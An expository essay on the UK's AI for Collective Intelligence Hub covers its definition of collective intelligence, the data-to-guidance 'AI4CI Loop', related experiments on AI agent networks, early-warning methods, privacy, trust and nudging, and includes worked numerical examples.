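# The AI for Collective Intelligence Hub (AI4CI): its concept of collective intelligence and human–AI systems

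## What the hub is and what it means by collective intelligence

The AI for Collective Intelligence Hub (AI4CI) is a British research programme on how artificial intelligence can help large groups of people, and the institutions that serve them, act well together. The University of Bristol leads it, in partnership with the universities of Bath, Cardiff, Exeter, Glasgow and Ulster, and University College London. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), supports it with £12 million, according to AI4CI's *UKRI Funds Groundbreaking AI Hub to Unlock Collective Intelligence* (2024). The grant runs from 1 February 2024 to 31 January 2029 (University of Bath, *AI for Collective Intelligence (AI4CI)*). EPSRC launched nine AI hubs together at a cost of £80 million (UKRI, *£100m boost in AI research will propel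 transformative innovations*). Six of them, including AI4CI, work on applications, and the other three work on the mathematics behind AI.

Seth Bullock, who holds a chair in data science at Bristol, directs the hub. He describes its main aim as putting "useful AI in the hands of regular people". The reasoning is that modern AI runs on data collected from the public, so the public should benefit from it directly. The hub's strategy paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence* (Bullock, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2024), gives the fullest account of the plan. It describes five application areas: healthcare, finance, the environment, pandemics and cities. Two further themes apply to all five. One is human-centred design, which concerns how people use and come to trust such systems, and the other is infrastructure and governance.

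The idea of funding this field came from Nesta, a British innovation foundation, rather than from universities. In March 2020, Nesta published *The Future of Minds and Machines*, a report on about 150 projects that combined AI with group effort. Nesta found no large-scale UK funding for this combination and named UKRI among the bodies that could provide it. It predicted that the first major funder to put in £10 million would have "a lasting impact on the future trajectory for AI". Bullock and colleagues present their strategy as a response to that report, but their emphasis is different. Nesta was interested in public participation, such as citizen science, crowdsourcing and digital democracy. The hub's plans focus much more on streams of data, and democracy is not one of its five application areas.

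### Monolithic and collective problems

In the hub's view, most AI research addresses "relatively monolithic" problems. Bullock and colleagues' examples are choosing the safest action for an autonomous car, translating a document from English to French, finding a cancer in a medical image and answering a hard question. The hub's researchers make the same point in an essay within Riedl, De Cremer and colleagues (2025), *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence*, where the examples include a drone avoiding obstacles and a program finding a bug in code. In each case, a single system takes in a problem and returns an answer, and whether the answer is right barely depends on what anyone else is doing.

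Against these they set five collective problems, whose outcome depends on how many people or devices act together:

- limiting a pandemic's impact by coordinating the measures against it;
- managing an extreme weather event with live physical and social data;
- avoiding a stock market crash by managing how trading programs interact;
- guiding city developers towards more sustainable, coordinated plans;
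- helping people with diabetes manage their condition together while their data stay private.

The market crash shows the contrast best. The University of Bath grant record attributes the crash to the interactions of many automated traders, each following its own algorithm. None of the programs has to be faulty. Making each one better at its own task may not help either. Bullock and colleagues cite 2012 work by John Cartlidge and others on how faster trading agents can make a market less efficient.

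Diabetes is collective in a weaker sense. One patient's blood sugar has no effect on another's, but software may find patterns in the patients' pooled records that no single record would reveal. A translation program also learns from many people's writing, but in the diabetes case, guidance returns to the same people whose records produced it and changes what they do next. This return of guidance, rather than the pooling of data, separates the two lists. The hub calls this circuit, from a population's data to guidance and back to its behaviour, the AI4CI Loop.

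### The definition, clause by clause

Bullock and colleagues define collective intelligence as "connected communities of people, devices, data and software". The communities must be "sensing and interacting" both "collaboratively" and "in real time", and must do this "to achieve positive outcomes at multiple scales".

The hub defines collective intelligence as a community, while most other definitions treat it as an ability that a group has or a gain that it makes. The hub's researchers are defining what they want to build. They note that their idea is close to research on socio-technical systems, which treats people and their technology as one system.

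People and software are easy to see as members of a collective because they act, while devices measure and transmit. Data do nothing by themselves, so including them makes sense only if the shared record counts as part of the system. The contact-tracing app that the UK's National Health Service ran during the COVID-19 pandemic had all four: people carrying phones, software that sent alerts, and a changing body of data on who might have been exposed to the virus.

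"Sensing" and "interacting" are separate requirements. A network of rain gauges senses, but its gauges don't interact. "Collaboratively" strictly implies a shared purpose, but the hub's subjects include financial markets, where traders compete. The word must therefore have a looser meaning, in which contributions combine whether or not the contributors intend it. The University of Bristol's *Bristol scientists supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative* supports this reading, since it describes collective intelligence as something that "already occurs naturally when people share, compare, and filter information".

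The hub includes "real time" because many of these problems change while people work on them. Bullock and colleagues recall that in 2022 data from unreliable laboratories distorted estimates of the COVID-19 reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects, so officials made under-informed decisions. Automatic error detection could have warned them sooner. A fast market crash leaves far less time to respond. City planning fits the phrase less well because plans for housing or transport take years. The hub responds that live data can inform long-term plans too, so "real time" must describe how the system gathers information rather than how quickly people make decisions.

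The last phrase, "multiple scales", refers to the aim of serving both a single patient and a national agency with the same system. A health department might use pandemic data to decide where to add testing capacity, and one person might use the same data to see the risks of a particular plan. Bullock and colleagues warn against reading "national-scale" to mean that decisions are made in one place. National, regional, local, household and personal decisions are all made at the same time, and diseases and financial shocks cross borders. The definition gives no rule for outcomes that are good at one of these levels and bad at another.

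### What others mean by the term

Nesta defines collective intelligence much more broadly, as the "enhanced capacity" that arises when people work together, often with technology, to bring in more information, ideas and insights. This definition requires neither technology nor speed, and it includes the first edition of the Oxford English Dictionary, which volunteers and editors took almost 70 years to assemble. It also includes prediction markets, because Nesta accepts methods based on competition. The purpose can be to make decisions, learn or innovate.

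The wisdom of crowds is a narrower claim about accuracy. According to Nesta, a large random group is on average better at making estimates or solving problems than any one individual. A thousand strangers whose guesses are averaged would not meet the hub's definition of collective intelligence, because they do not interact.

Psychologists use the term "collective intelligence" for something they can measure in small teams. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, studied 699 people working on varied tasks in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The same pattern in individuals led to the idea of general intelligence, and the same statistical method produced a single factor for groups, the "c factor". According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing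 teams*, it accounted for 43% of the variation in scores across the tasks. It correlated only weakly with the average IQ of a group's members (0.15) and with their highest IQ (0.19).

Researchers still dispute how solid the c factor is. Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. The factor's proponents have pooled a much larger sample of 1,356 groups, but only from their own studies. A separate meta-analysis, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found a moderate correlation of 0.26 between the c factor and performance on other group tasks. More important for the comparison with the hub, the c factor comes in degrees, belongs to a small team, and doesn't depend on whether the team's aims are good.

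Swarm intelligence is coordination among many simple units, such as ants or small robots, that follow local rules without a leader. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that natural collectives have long inspired engineers, and Nesta lists swarm intelligence among the methods of AI. Unlike an ant colony, the hub's collectives include people, who have their own plans and reasons to distrust advice.

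### Beating the best member

There is a stricter way to decide whether a group is intelligent, which is to ask whether it does better than its best member working alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write this as a formula:

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is what member *i* achieves alone on task *x*, *g* is what the group achieves, and *I* is the way in which the members interact. The formula isolates the gain from interaction. Oddly, a group may stop counting as intelligent when a brilliant newcomer joins, even though its answers are no worse than before, because the newcomer raises the level the group must exceed. The test also needs a task that one member could attempt alone, such as an exam question. It is hard to apply to slowing an epidemic, because there is no individual performance to compare with the group's.

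Li and colleagues applied the test to MoltBook, a social media platform where more than two million AI agents post and comment. They added "probing agents" that looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers, which other agents could respond to or ignore. The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, chosen so that no single leading model of the time could reliably answer them. An easier task was school arithmetic with the facts spread across several agents' comments, so that a solver had to read and combine them. The easiest task was to count by reading the last number in the thread and posting the next.

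| Task | Posts | Posts with no response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | At least one correct comment on 0.19% of questions; whole thread correct on 0.14% |
| Scattered arithmetic | 103 | 90.3% | 12 attempts at a solution, 11 of them correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 17 comments, 6 of them following the sequence |

Two leading models, each working alone, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, and that sparse and shallow interaction is the bottleneck.

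Most of the headline gap comes from questions that drew no comments, because the lone models had to answer while the agents on MoltBook could ignore questions. The 35 exam questions that did draw comments make a fairer comparison. The threads reached the right answer on three of them (8.6%), against five (14.3%) and seven (20.0%) for the two models. The group still did worse, but only by two and four questions. Li and colleagues also gave the comments, stripped of explicit answers, to nine models as hints. Three models improved, five did worse and one stayed the same, with no change larger than four questions.

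The arithmetic result is more telling because hardly any agents engaged, although those that did could nearly always combine what others had written. This is good evidence that putting members on the same network is not enough for collective intelligence, which supports the hub's decision to include "interacting" as well as "connected" in its definition. However, the experiment is poor evidence of what AI agents could do together if someone organised them, as designers of smaller multi-agent systems do by assigning roles and turns.

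### Three hard cases

Wikipedia is many people's first example of collective intelligence. Nesta cites it, as do Li and colleagues. It combines people, software and data, and it produces something of value. But its editors need not work at the same time, and an article may take shape over years, so a plain reading of "real time" in the hub's definition leaves Wikipedia outside or at the edge. Nesta's figure of 1.8 edits per second could count as real time, but only if the phrase is stretched to cover any busy website. This is a real weakness in a definition of collective intelligence in general, but it matters little if the definition only describes the systems the hub wants to build.

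A flash crash, in which a market collapses within minutes, poses the opposite problem. Connected programs sense prices, interact very quickly and affect everything from a small saver's money to a national economy, so the crash meets every part of the definition except "positive outcomes". The same traders, using the same software and network, might therefore count as a collective intelligence in the morning but not in the afternoon.

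MoltBook, the third case, has no people among its members. The performance test doesn't require any, so a better-organised society of agents could pass it. The hub's definition may require people, because the grammar of the phrase "people, devices, data and software" suggests that a collective needs all four.

The crash shows the most consequential choice in the hub's definition, which is that a group counts as collectively intelligent only if it succeeds, and succeeds at something good. Definitions of individual intelligence usually allow for clever people who fail or do harm. Reading "to achieve" as a statement of aim would soften the hub's definition, so that a well-meant system that failed, such as a badly designed health app, would still qualify. A market that crashed would not, because a market as a whole has no aim.

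Defining collective intelligence by its positive outcomes has clear advantages for an engineering programme. Researchers cannot call a system intelligent merely because it is large, fast and well connected, and they have to look at what happens to the people involved. But the definition also makes it contradictory to say that a collective intelligence did damage, and nobody can tell whether a new system qualifies until its results are in. It is also harder to test whether AI improves collective intelligence, because a system that made things worse would no longer count as one and its bad result would be excluded. For a fair test, a researcher has to describe the system first, by its members and their interactions, and measure the outcome separately. The definition also does not specify who decides which outcomes are positive.

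### Where the funding rules draw the line

The hub's Rapid Response Fund, worth £1 million according to AI4CI's *Rapid Response Funded Projects* (2025), makes small grants to outside projects. AI4CI's *Lessons learned and FAQs* sets out what the fund covers, which clarifies some of what the hub's definition of collective intelligence leaves open. Projects may involve animals or robots, but "human social systems should be the primary target of the research". A study of MoltBook for its own sake would therefore be unlikely to qualify, but a study of how such agents change a forum that people use would fit. Theoretical work on collective intelligence is eligible if it adds to understanding or could lead to practical use.

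The fund is less strict about what counts as AI. A proposal need not include machine learning, and AI4CI states that its idea of AI extends beyond large language models and other generative systems. A simulation of a crowd leaving a stadium, with simple rules for each simulated person, could count. But reviewers object when applicants treat either the AI or the collective intelligence as background, and applicants are advised to be specific about both.

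AI4CI's *Apply for funding*, which describes awards expected to be below £50,000, also requires every project to have at least one UK academic partner and at least one partner from outside academia, such as a company, a charity or a local council. The outside partner must contribute cash, staff time, data or something else of stated value, and ideally the total contributions match the grant. This is a rough proxy for "positive outcomes", since an organisation outside the university has to want the result enough to contribute to it. It doesn't show whether the people the project is meant to help want the result too.

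## How the AI4CI Loop works and what it takes from complex-systems science

The AI4CI Loop starts and finishes with a population going about its business. In the diagram in AI4CI's *About the Hub*, it runs clockwise from "Gather Intelligence" to "Machine Learning Analytics", "Collective Intelligence Policies", "Smart Agents", "Inform Behaviour" and "Real World Collective System", and then begins again. One trip round looks like this:

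1. A collective, such as a city's drivers or a region's patients, does something.
2. Phones, sensors, medical tests and official records capture part of what it did.
3. Machine learning finds patterns in the data, some about everyone, some about subgroups and some about single people.
4. Agencies and designers turn the findings into policies, which settle how to respond.
5. Smart agents, meaning software that deals directly with a user, fit the response to that user's situation.
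6. People and agencies follow the guidance or ignore it, and either way the next batch of data includes the result.

"Policies" is the vaguest of these labels. The loop needs both policies in the government sense, which are decisions such as opening a test centre, and policies in the machine-learning sense, which are rules that set what a program does in each situation.

In their 2025 essay within Riedl and colleagues, the hub's researchers call gathering intelligence the "aggregative" half of the loop because it reduces many records to a few findings. They consider this half conventional in AI and data science. They call informing behaviour "disaggregative" because it turns a few findings into many pieces of guidance, each suited to one user. They describe joining the two halves as "more novel".

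The aggregative half of the loop is conventional. Newton (2025), in *AI helping to better plan shifts and bed space in A&E*, reported that English hospitals were already using AI to forecast when emergency departments would be busiest. Bullock and colleagues also accept that many of the component technologies exist, including recommender systems and conversational AI, and ask why nobody yet runs them together routinely. The combination is only partly new, though, because navigation apps already collect drivers' speeds and send each driver a route. The hub aims for a loop that also serves public agencies and accounts for how its guidance changes the population that supplied the data.

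### A pandemic, step by step

During a COVID-19 wave, hospitals and community test sites record test results, but the records are held by different groups of doctors, public health staff and analysts, and they arrive late. The delay matters most while a new variant is growing exponentially. If cases double every week and results take a week to arrive, officials see half the current number of cases.

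Analysts use these data to estimate the reproduction number. A crude way to do so is to divide the cases in one round of infection by the cases in the round before. Suppose that an epidemic is steady at 1,000 cases a round, so the true number is 1, and that a laboratory starts reporting 400 of every 1,000 positive samples as negative:

| Round | True cases | Reported cases | Estimated reproduction number |
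|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Fault begins | 1,000 | 600 | 0.6 |
| Fault continues | 1,000 | 600 | 1.0 |
| Fault ends | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.67 |

The estimate is wrong when the fault begins and when it ends, but correct in between, even though 40% of the cases are missing. An official who saw only this number would first think the epidemic was collapsing and later that it was surging.

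The real episode Bullock and colleagues have in mind involved errors at the private Immensa laboratory. (They date the distorted estimates to 2022, but the faulty results came from autumn 2021, and the official findings came in 2022.) Their remedy includes change-point detection, a family of methods for finding when a data series starts to behave differently. These methods would flag both a faulty laboratory and a real new wave, so analysts need a second source to tell them apart. Hospital admissions, for example, would stay level if only the laboratory had changed. This is a good reason for the hub's plan to combine several indicators of the epidemic.

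With reliable estimates for each area, officials could then make policy decisions beyond adjusting testing, such as when to trace contacts or ask people to isolate, and how to share out hospital capacity. The hub's researchers propose interactive portals that would show officials familiar measures, such as the reproduction number and excess deaths, and show members of the public their own risks.

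The National Health Service (NHS) contact-tracing app already worked as a simple version of the smart agent, since some people it alerted presumably stayed at home. Bullock and colleagues map the rate of alerts against the level and growth of cases in each region on two dates. On 20 December 2020, the alpha variant was spreading in the south-east of England despite a lockdown. On 31 July 2021, high case numbers were triggering many alerts.

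The app's alerts guide the people who receive them and also provide data for analysts, which makes the results of the next cycle of the loop harder to interpret. A fall in alerts could mean that the guidance is working, with people staying at home and infections dropping, or that people have grown tired of the app and switched it off. The hub's pandemic research focuses particularly on how the app affects behaviour.

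### When everyone gets the same advice

Unlike advice to one person, guidance to a population changes the conditions that made it correct.

Two roads connect the same two places. Each takes 10 + *n*/50 minutes when *n* drivers use it. One morning 400 drivers take the northern road, which takes 18 minutes, and 600 take the southern road, which takes 22. If an app tells a single southern driver to switch, that driver's trip takes 18.02 minutes, a saving of almost four minutes.

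Now the app advises all 1,000 drivers to take the northern road, and they all do. That road takes 30 minutes, and everyone is worse off than before. If the app responds to the jam by recommending the empty southern road to everyone, the jam moves there.

| Drivers north / south | Minutes north / south | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 400 / 600 | 18 / 22 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 30 / – | 30 |
| 500 / 500 | 20 / 20 | 20 |

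The best result, an even split, saves the average driver only 0.4 minutes compared with no guidance, whereas the careless advice adds 9.6. So in this example, bad coordination lengthens trips far more than good coordination shortens them, though good coordination would save more time if drivers were split less evenly to begin with.

The app also has to predict how many drivers will follow its advice. The goal is for exactly 100 southern drivers to switch. If half of those advised are likely to comply, the app should advise 200, but if that estimate is wrong and many more than 100 switch, the average trip becomes longer than it was with no advice. The calculation therefore has to include an estimate of how far people trust the guidance, which may change after a single morning of bad results.

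Bullock and colleagues point out that software which supports one person's decision also affects others, and that a typical AI agent still favours its main user. They want agents to consider and communicate the wider effects of their recommendations. In the road example, an agent that did so would sometimes leave its own user on the slower road.

### When the past stops being a guide

Bullock and colleagues describe all machine learning as a gamble that the future will resemble the past. The gamble fails when the process that produces the data changes over time (non-stationarity).

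Hospital forecasting in Bristol is a clear example. In *Can we accurately forecast non-elective bed occupancy and admissions in the NHS*, Eyles, Redaniel and colleagues built a model from 1,291 days of admissions between September 2016 and March 2020. It used the day of the week, holidays, temperature and rainfall, and the researchers tested it on a six-week forecast. Their data stopped just as COVID-19 arrived. By 2023, when NIHR ARC West, the regional health research body behind the work, published its summary *Forecasting unplanned admissions*, the team was recalibrating the model for the period after the pandemic. The researchers had identified the old patterns correctly, but those patterns no longer held well enough.

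A tipping point is a more abrupt kind of change. Past a threshold, a small further push moves the system into a different state, where it stays after the push ends. In a bank run, for example, the bank does not recover when the rumour that started the run turns out to be false.

A system can cross a threshold without reaching a tipping point. A hospital, for example, can run out of beds on Monday and have some free on Thursday. Whether it is "full" is also a matter of judgement. *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* uses Swedish guidelines, and its highest category is occupancy above 115%. The researchers compared the number of patients with the number of staffed beds, and chief physicians generally estimated how many patients their staff could look after.

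Scientists who study physical and biological systems have looked for warnings that a tipping point is near. The best-known warning is critical slowing down. As some kinds of tipping point approach, the forces that pull the system back to normal weaken, so it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. The simplest model is

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + noise

Here *x* is the system's distance from its normal state, and *a* is the share of that distance that remains one step later. After five steps, 3% of a disturbance remains if *a* is 0.5, and 59% remains if *a* is 0.9. If *a* is 1, the system does not move back towards its normal state.

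Nobody can see *a* directly, but it leaves traces in the data. Each value comes to resemble the one before it more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The swings also get larger. In a steady state the variance of *x* must be the same from one step to the next, so it equals *a*² times itself plus the variance of the noise. Rearranging gives

variance of *x* = variance of the noise / (1 − *a*²)

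When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the multiplier on the noise rises from 1.33 to 5.26, so the system's variance roughly quadruples even though the disturbances are no bigger.

The same equation shows how the warning can fail. If *a* stays at 0.5 and the noise gets four times stronger, the variance rises to almost the same level even though no tipping point is near. Checking autocorrelation as well would catch that false alarm. But in social systems the disturbances are often connected, because one day's news leads to the next day's, and connected disturbances also raise autocorrelation.

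Missed warnings are just as serious. A large enough shock can push a system over the threshold while *a* is still low, so there is no slowing down to detect. Even when the decline is gradual, the system may cross the threshold before there are enough data to detect it. If the true value of *a* is 0.5, an estimate from 20 observations is typically wrong by about 0.2. Collecting 20 observations of weekly health data takes nearly five months, and an epidemic can rise and fall in that time.

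The method can also fail in social systems because, unlike lakes, they can change in response to a warning. If a regulator announces that a market is close to a crash, investors may sell and cause one. They may also reduce their risks and prevent it, in which case the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

Bullock and colleagues share some of this doubt. They see the large scale of the hub's systems as a chance to test these warning signals, but they leave open whether the signals can be "effective for complex fast-moving socio-technical systems", even though their own plans depend on the answer. They hope to use prices, news and social media to give financial regulators early warnings of bubbles and crashes, and to validate the models in a test environment run by the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. They add that a warning system for flash crashes would have to work as fast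 as the crashes themselves. They also want to find tipping points in people's willingness to use AI guidance, which may change slowly enough to give the method a better chance of working.

### Many decision-makers, one population

The system has to serve national agencies, councils and households at the same time, so Bullock and colleagues look to the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people govern shared resources such as fisheries and water supplies. Ostrom described polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision-making operate at different scales and each has some freedom to make its own rules.

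The idea fits epidemics well because a national average can conceal opposite local trends. Suppose two regions have 500 cases each, with a reproduction number of 1.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. Their 1,000 cases lead to another 1,000, so the national reproduction number is 1 and the epidemic looks stable. But 700 of the new cases are in the growing region and 300 in the shrinking one, and these lead to 1,160 more. The national number has risen to 1.16, although neither region's own number has changed. A council in the growing region that waited for the national number to rise would have responded one round of infections late.

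Bullock and colleagues describe the ideal system as "hierarchical", which is not quite the same as polycentric. In a hierarchy, the council would need permission to act on its own figures, whereas Ostrom's polycentric approach would leave it some room to act alone. The strategy leaves open who should decide when local and national guidance conflict.

Serving every level at once also makes privacy harder to protect. The hub wants to learn about the whole population, subgroups and individuals from the same records, and published figures that identify no one separately can expose personal data when combined. Suppose a clinic reports an average blood sugar of 8.0 for ten patients and 7.5 for the nine who belong to some subgroup. Subtracting the totals gives the tenth patient's level, 80 − 67.5 = 12.5. Adding random noise to the figures makes this inference harder, but it blurs the results most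 for small groups, where specific guidance may be most useful.

One method the hub proposes is federated learning, in which hospitals or devices keep their records and share only the adjustments that those records make to a common model. This reduces the number of places that hold raw data, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the adjustments. Cangxiong Chen, a hub researcher, has studied this kind of leak. Another option is synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. Bullock and colleagues warn that synthetic data works well only where researchers already understand the system behind the real data. Otherwise, they cannot be sure that the artificial records preserve the relationships that matter.

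### What the hub has built

Ensor Palacios, a researcher at Bath, has worked on the hub's forecast of bed occupancy in two Bristol hospitals, which is meant to warn them before they run out of capacity, according to AI4CI's *SPOTLIGHT* (2025). The University of Bath lists a paper by Palacios and colleagues, *Bed occupancy forecast for decision-making during periods of high hospital pressure*, published in November 2026. The earlier Bristol model predicted admissions better than occupancy because it is hard to predict how long a patient will stay, according to NIHR ARC West.

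The forecast is mainly part of gathering intelligence. Warning managers begins to inform behaviour, but the warning is a single message to an institution, not the individual guidance that the hub considers novel. If managers respond by postponing operations, occupancy will fall below the forecast, and the model will seem wrong unless someone records the postponements.

In July 2025 AI4CI announced four projects supported by its Rapid Response Fund. They cover the loop unevenly:

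| Project | Gathering intelligence | Informing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency economies (Cardiff) | Combines AI and crowdsourcing to model places where people pay for goods in cryptocurrency | None in the plan |
| Research funding (Leeds) | Collects and combines preferences about which projects to fund | Changes how funders select projects |
| Company sustainability (Exeter) | Detects biased sources in news, company reports and research | Gives investors and companies more reliable confidence ratings |
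| Lung disease (Bristol) | Learns from 50,000 users of a health app and 900 people with smartwatches | Could warn patients days before a flare-up |

The lung disease project comes closest to the full loop. It concerns chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, whose flare-ups send more than 100,000 people in the UK to hospital every year. The project would use data from many patients to warn individual patients, who could then act on the warning. The researchers would face the same difficulty as a regulator who predicts a crash. If a patient acts on a warning and stays well, the warning will look like a false alarm in the data. The researchers would therefore need to compare patients who receive warnings with similar patients who do not.

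These small grants are unlikely to produce a complete system. AI4CI says that most of the projects last less than a year, and it discourages proposals to spend most of the budget on software development.

The hub's publications also lean towards gathering intelligence. Most of the 2025 papers listed by AI4CI concern forecasting, classification or simulation, on subjects from bond markets to natural habitats. A 2024 paper by Robert Challen and others bears directly on the pandemic example. According to its title, combined results from panels of tests are a poor estimate of how common a disease is unless analysts adjust for test errors.

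Work on informing behaviour is mostly about how people use technology. For instance, Sam Gordon James studies how smartwatches could help manage type 1 diabetes, according to another profile in AI4CI's *SPOTLIGHT* (2025). Such research could help someone design a smart agent, but it does not connect the agent to a population's data.

None of this work completes the loop. The ten headlines on the hub's website in March 2026 were about researchers and public events, with no announcement of a working system (AI4CI, 2026). AI4CI's *Pandemic Resilience* still describes the portals for officials and the public as something the hub could develop if it solves the problems of data quality, privacy and regional variation. The only complete loop in the pandemic example, from people's contacts to alerts and back to their behaviour, is the NHS app, which was running more than three years before the hub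 began.

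## Trust, representation and whose interests the systems serve

Bullock and colleagues argue that their systems can help only if people and agencies trust them enough to use them, so the systems must deserve, win and keep that trust.

Individuals and agencies need to trust the systems in different ways. A patient has to trust a system with personal data and trust its advice. A health agency has to trust that the combined findings are reliable, and that the system won't damage the agency's reputation by treating some users badly.

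### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness justifies it. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes the European Commission's expert group on AI, which describes trust partly as "the willingness of one party to depend on another in a risky situation". *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of public views on an AI tool for childbirth care, treats trustworthiness as competence combined with a moral commitment to the people who depend on it. By that standard, the publishers of a reliable tide table can be trustworthy, but the table itself cannot, because it can't make a moral commitment to its users.

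The hub takes its account of what should earn trust from the same expert group. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements, which Bullock and colleagues shorten and in one case replace:

| Expert group's requirement | Hub's version | What the hub's version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Empowering human agency | Oversight |
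| Technical robustness and safety | Security | Accuracy, reliability and a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy | Data quality and rules on access |
| Transparency | Transparency | Nothing |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Explicit mention of diversity |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Value alignment | Effects on society and nature |
| Accountability | Accountability | Nothing |

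Most of these changes may be loose paraphrase, since the hub plans for governance and environmental impact elsewhere in its strategy. But value alignment differs from societal well-being. A route app that sends traffic past a school to save its drivers a minute is aligned with the drivers' values but makes the neighbourhood worse. The hub's researchers bring the two ideas closer in their 2025 essay within Riedl and colleagues, where they use value alignment to mean that an agent's behaviour should be "pro-social and ethical".

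Some of these properties are much easier to check than others. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, a survey of the research, reports that technical requirements such as robustness often have established tests, while human-centred ones call for ethical, legal and cultural judgement. Bullock and colleagues ask which signs of trustworthiness users would readily recognise, but familiar signs can mislead. For example, *Trusting Intelligent Machines* (Andras, Esterle and colleagues, 2018) notes that users take the padlock beside a web address as a sign that the site is trustworthy. The padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, so a fraudulent shop can have one too.

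### Use without trust, and trust without good reason

The first step of the hub's argument holds for a smart agent, which can't help someone who ignores it, but it holds less well for the rest of the loop. Patients can benefit from a hospital's bed forecast without knowing it exists, although the managers still have to use it. Wider use also doesn't always make a system more helpful. In the earlier road example, the worst jam came when every driver followed the app.

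The second step is weaker because people often use systems they distrust. Bullock and colleagues propose work with credit-rating tools that draw on psychological data. A borrower who distrusts such a rating may still accept it to get the loan. High uptake is therefore poor evidence of trust when people have no real alternative.

Trust can also be misplaced. Andras and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate the intelligence of machines whose workings they can't see. People also make the opposite mistake, often preferring a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better.

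Bullock and colleagues expect users to lose trust after bad experiences, and want to learn how to measure the loss and restore trust. Whether restoring it is good depends on the method. Andras and colleagues suggest that if a satellite navigation system sends a driver on an unusual route, it can keep the driver's trust by explaining that an accident has blocked the normal one. They also discuss machines that apologise or express guilt, but concede that, at least for now, any appearance of emotion deceives the user. An apology could also restore trust in a system that is still faulty.

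### Whether to trust AI at all

Bryson (2018), in *No One Should Trust AI*, rejects the hub's framing of the problem. For Bryson, trust is a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. AI is a set of techniques for building software, so it can't be anyone's peer. People also shouldn't need to trust it, because developers can keep records of what they built, how they tested it and what it did. Bryson notes that after a fatal crash involving a driverless car, investigators could establish within a week what the car had detected and why it acted as it did, and the company then had to answer for the crash.

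Andras and colleagues defend the idea of trusting machines by dividing trust into three kinds. Inductive trust comes from experience, as when a commuter stops worrying about a self-driving car that has behaved well every day. Social trust involves judging how another party will pursue its own goals. Moral trust rests on shared values. They think machines might eventually earn even moral trust by learning the norms of a mixed society of people and computers.

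The two sides partly agree. Andras and colleagues also want archived code and data, repeatable decisions and a named person or organisation with legal responsibility. They point out that people often trust an institution instead of a machine, as when a patient accepts a medical system's advice because they trust the doctor. Bryson likewise wants AI to make institutions more trustworthy. This suggests that the hub should ask whether the health service or bank behind a smart agent deserves trust.

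Accountability doesn't remove the need for trust, though. A person with diabetes who gets advice about insulin at night has to decide whether to follow it without being able to audit the software first. Records of single decisions can also miss collective harm. If an app sends 1,000 drivers onto the same road, each driver's record may show that the road was the faster one when the app recommended it. The fault appears only when someone examines all the recommendations together, so systems like the hub's need records of the combined recommendations too.

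### Guidance and nudging

Bullock and colleagues also admit in a footnote that offering "guidance" can resemble nudging, which means changing how choices are presented so that people are more likely to pick a particular one. For example, an employer might enroll workers in a pension unless they opt out. Citing a 2012 article by Tom Goodwin, they say that nudging was discredited because it tends to disempower or even coerce people instead of fully informing them.

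Governments still use nudges, and their defenders reply that every form has to present its options somehow, so "discredited" is too strong. But the worry fits some of the hub's plans. One pandemic proposal is to show people personal risk scenarios to "increase adherence", which makes compliance the goal. The strategy paper describes agents that "inform behavioural change at scale", where AI4CI's *Human-Centered Design* uses the stronger word "achieve".

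An app can steer its users even when everything it shows them is true. Suppose it has ten accurate scenarios for a user's trip to a crowded event and displays the most frightening one because that one keeps the most people at home. A fairer design would show the range of likely outcomes and say whether the advice is meant to protect the user, other people or hospital capacity. It might change fewer people's behaviour, so a team that judged its agents only by behavioural change would have a reason to reject it.

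### Why the typical case fails unusual people

Machine learning usually looks for patterns that hold across most of the data. Bullock and colleagues warn that this can fail outliers, who are often the people most in need of support.

Suppose that 90 patients need a dose of 10 and another 10 patients need 20. The average need is 11, which is wrong by 1 for the majority and by 9 for the minority. A model restricted to one dose would choose 11 if its designers told it to minimise the squared errors, a common choice. Other aims give other doses:

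| Single dose | Aim | Error for 90 patients | Error for 10 patients | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Smallest average error | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 11 | Smallest average squared error | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 15 | Smallest error for the worst-off patient | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Of the three doses, the one that is worst for the minority has the lowest average error, so an evaluation that reported only average error would rank it first.

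The hub responds by fitting the guidance to individuals and groups, which here means giving two doses. That works if the system can tell which patients need which dose and has enough records from the smaller group. Suppose needs within each group vary with a standard deviation of 3. The typical error in estimating a group's average need is then 3/√90, or about 0.3, for the 90 majority patients and 3/√10, or about 0.9, for the 10 minority patients. With 10,000 minority patients, the error for that group falls to 0.03, which supports the hub's claim that working at national scale can help marginalised groups.

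A larger dataset doesn't help people who are missing from it. Some of the patients the hub most wants to reach have health conditions or living circumstances that limit their use of technology, and the hub will learn little about those without a smartwatch from millions of smartwatch records.

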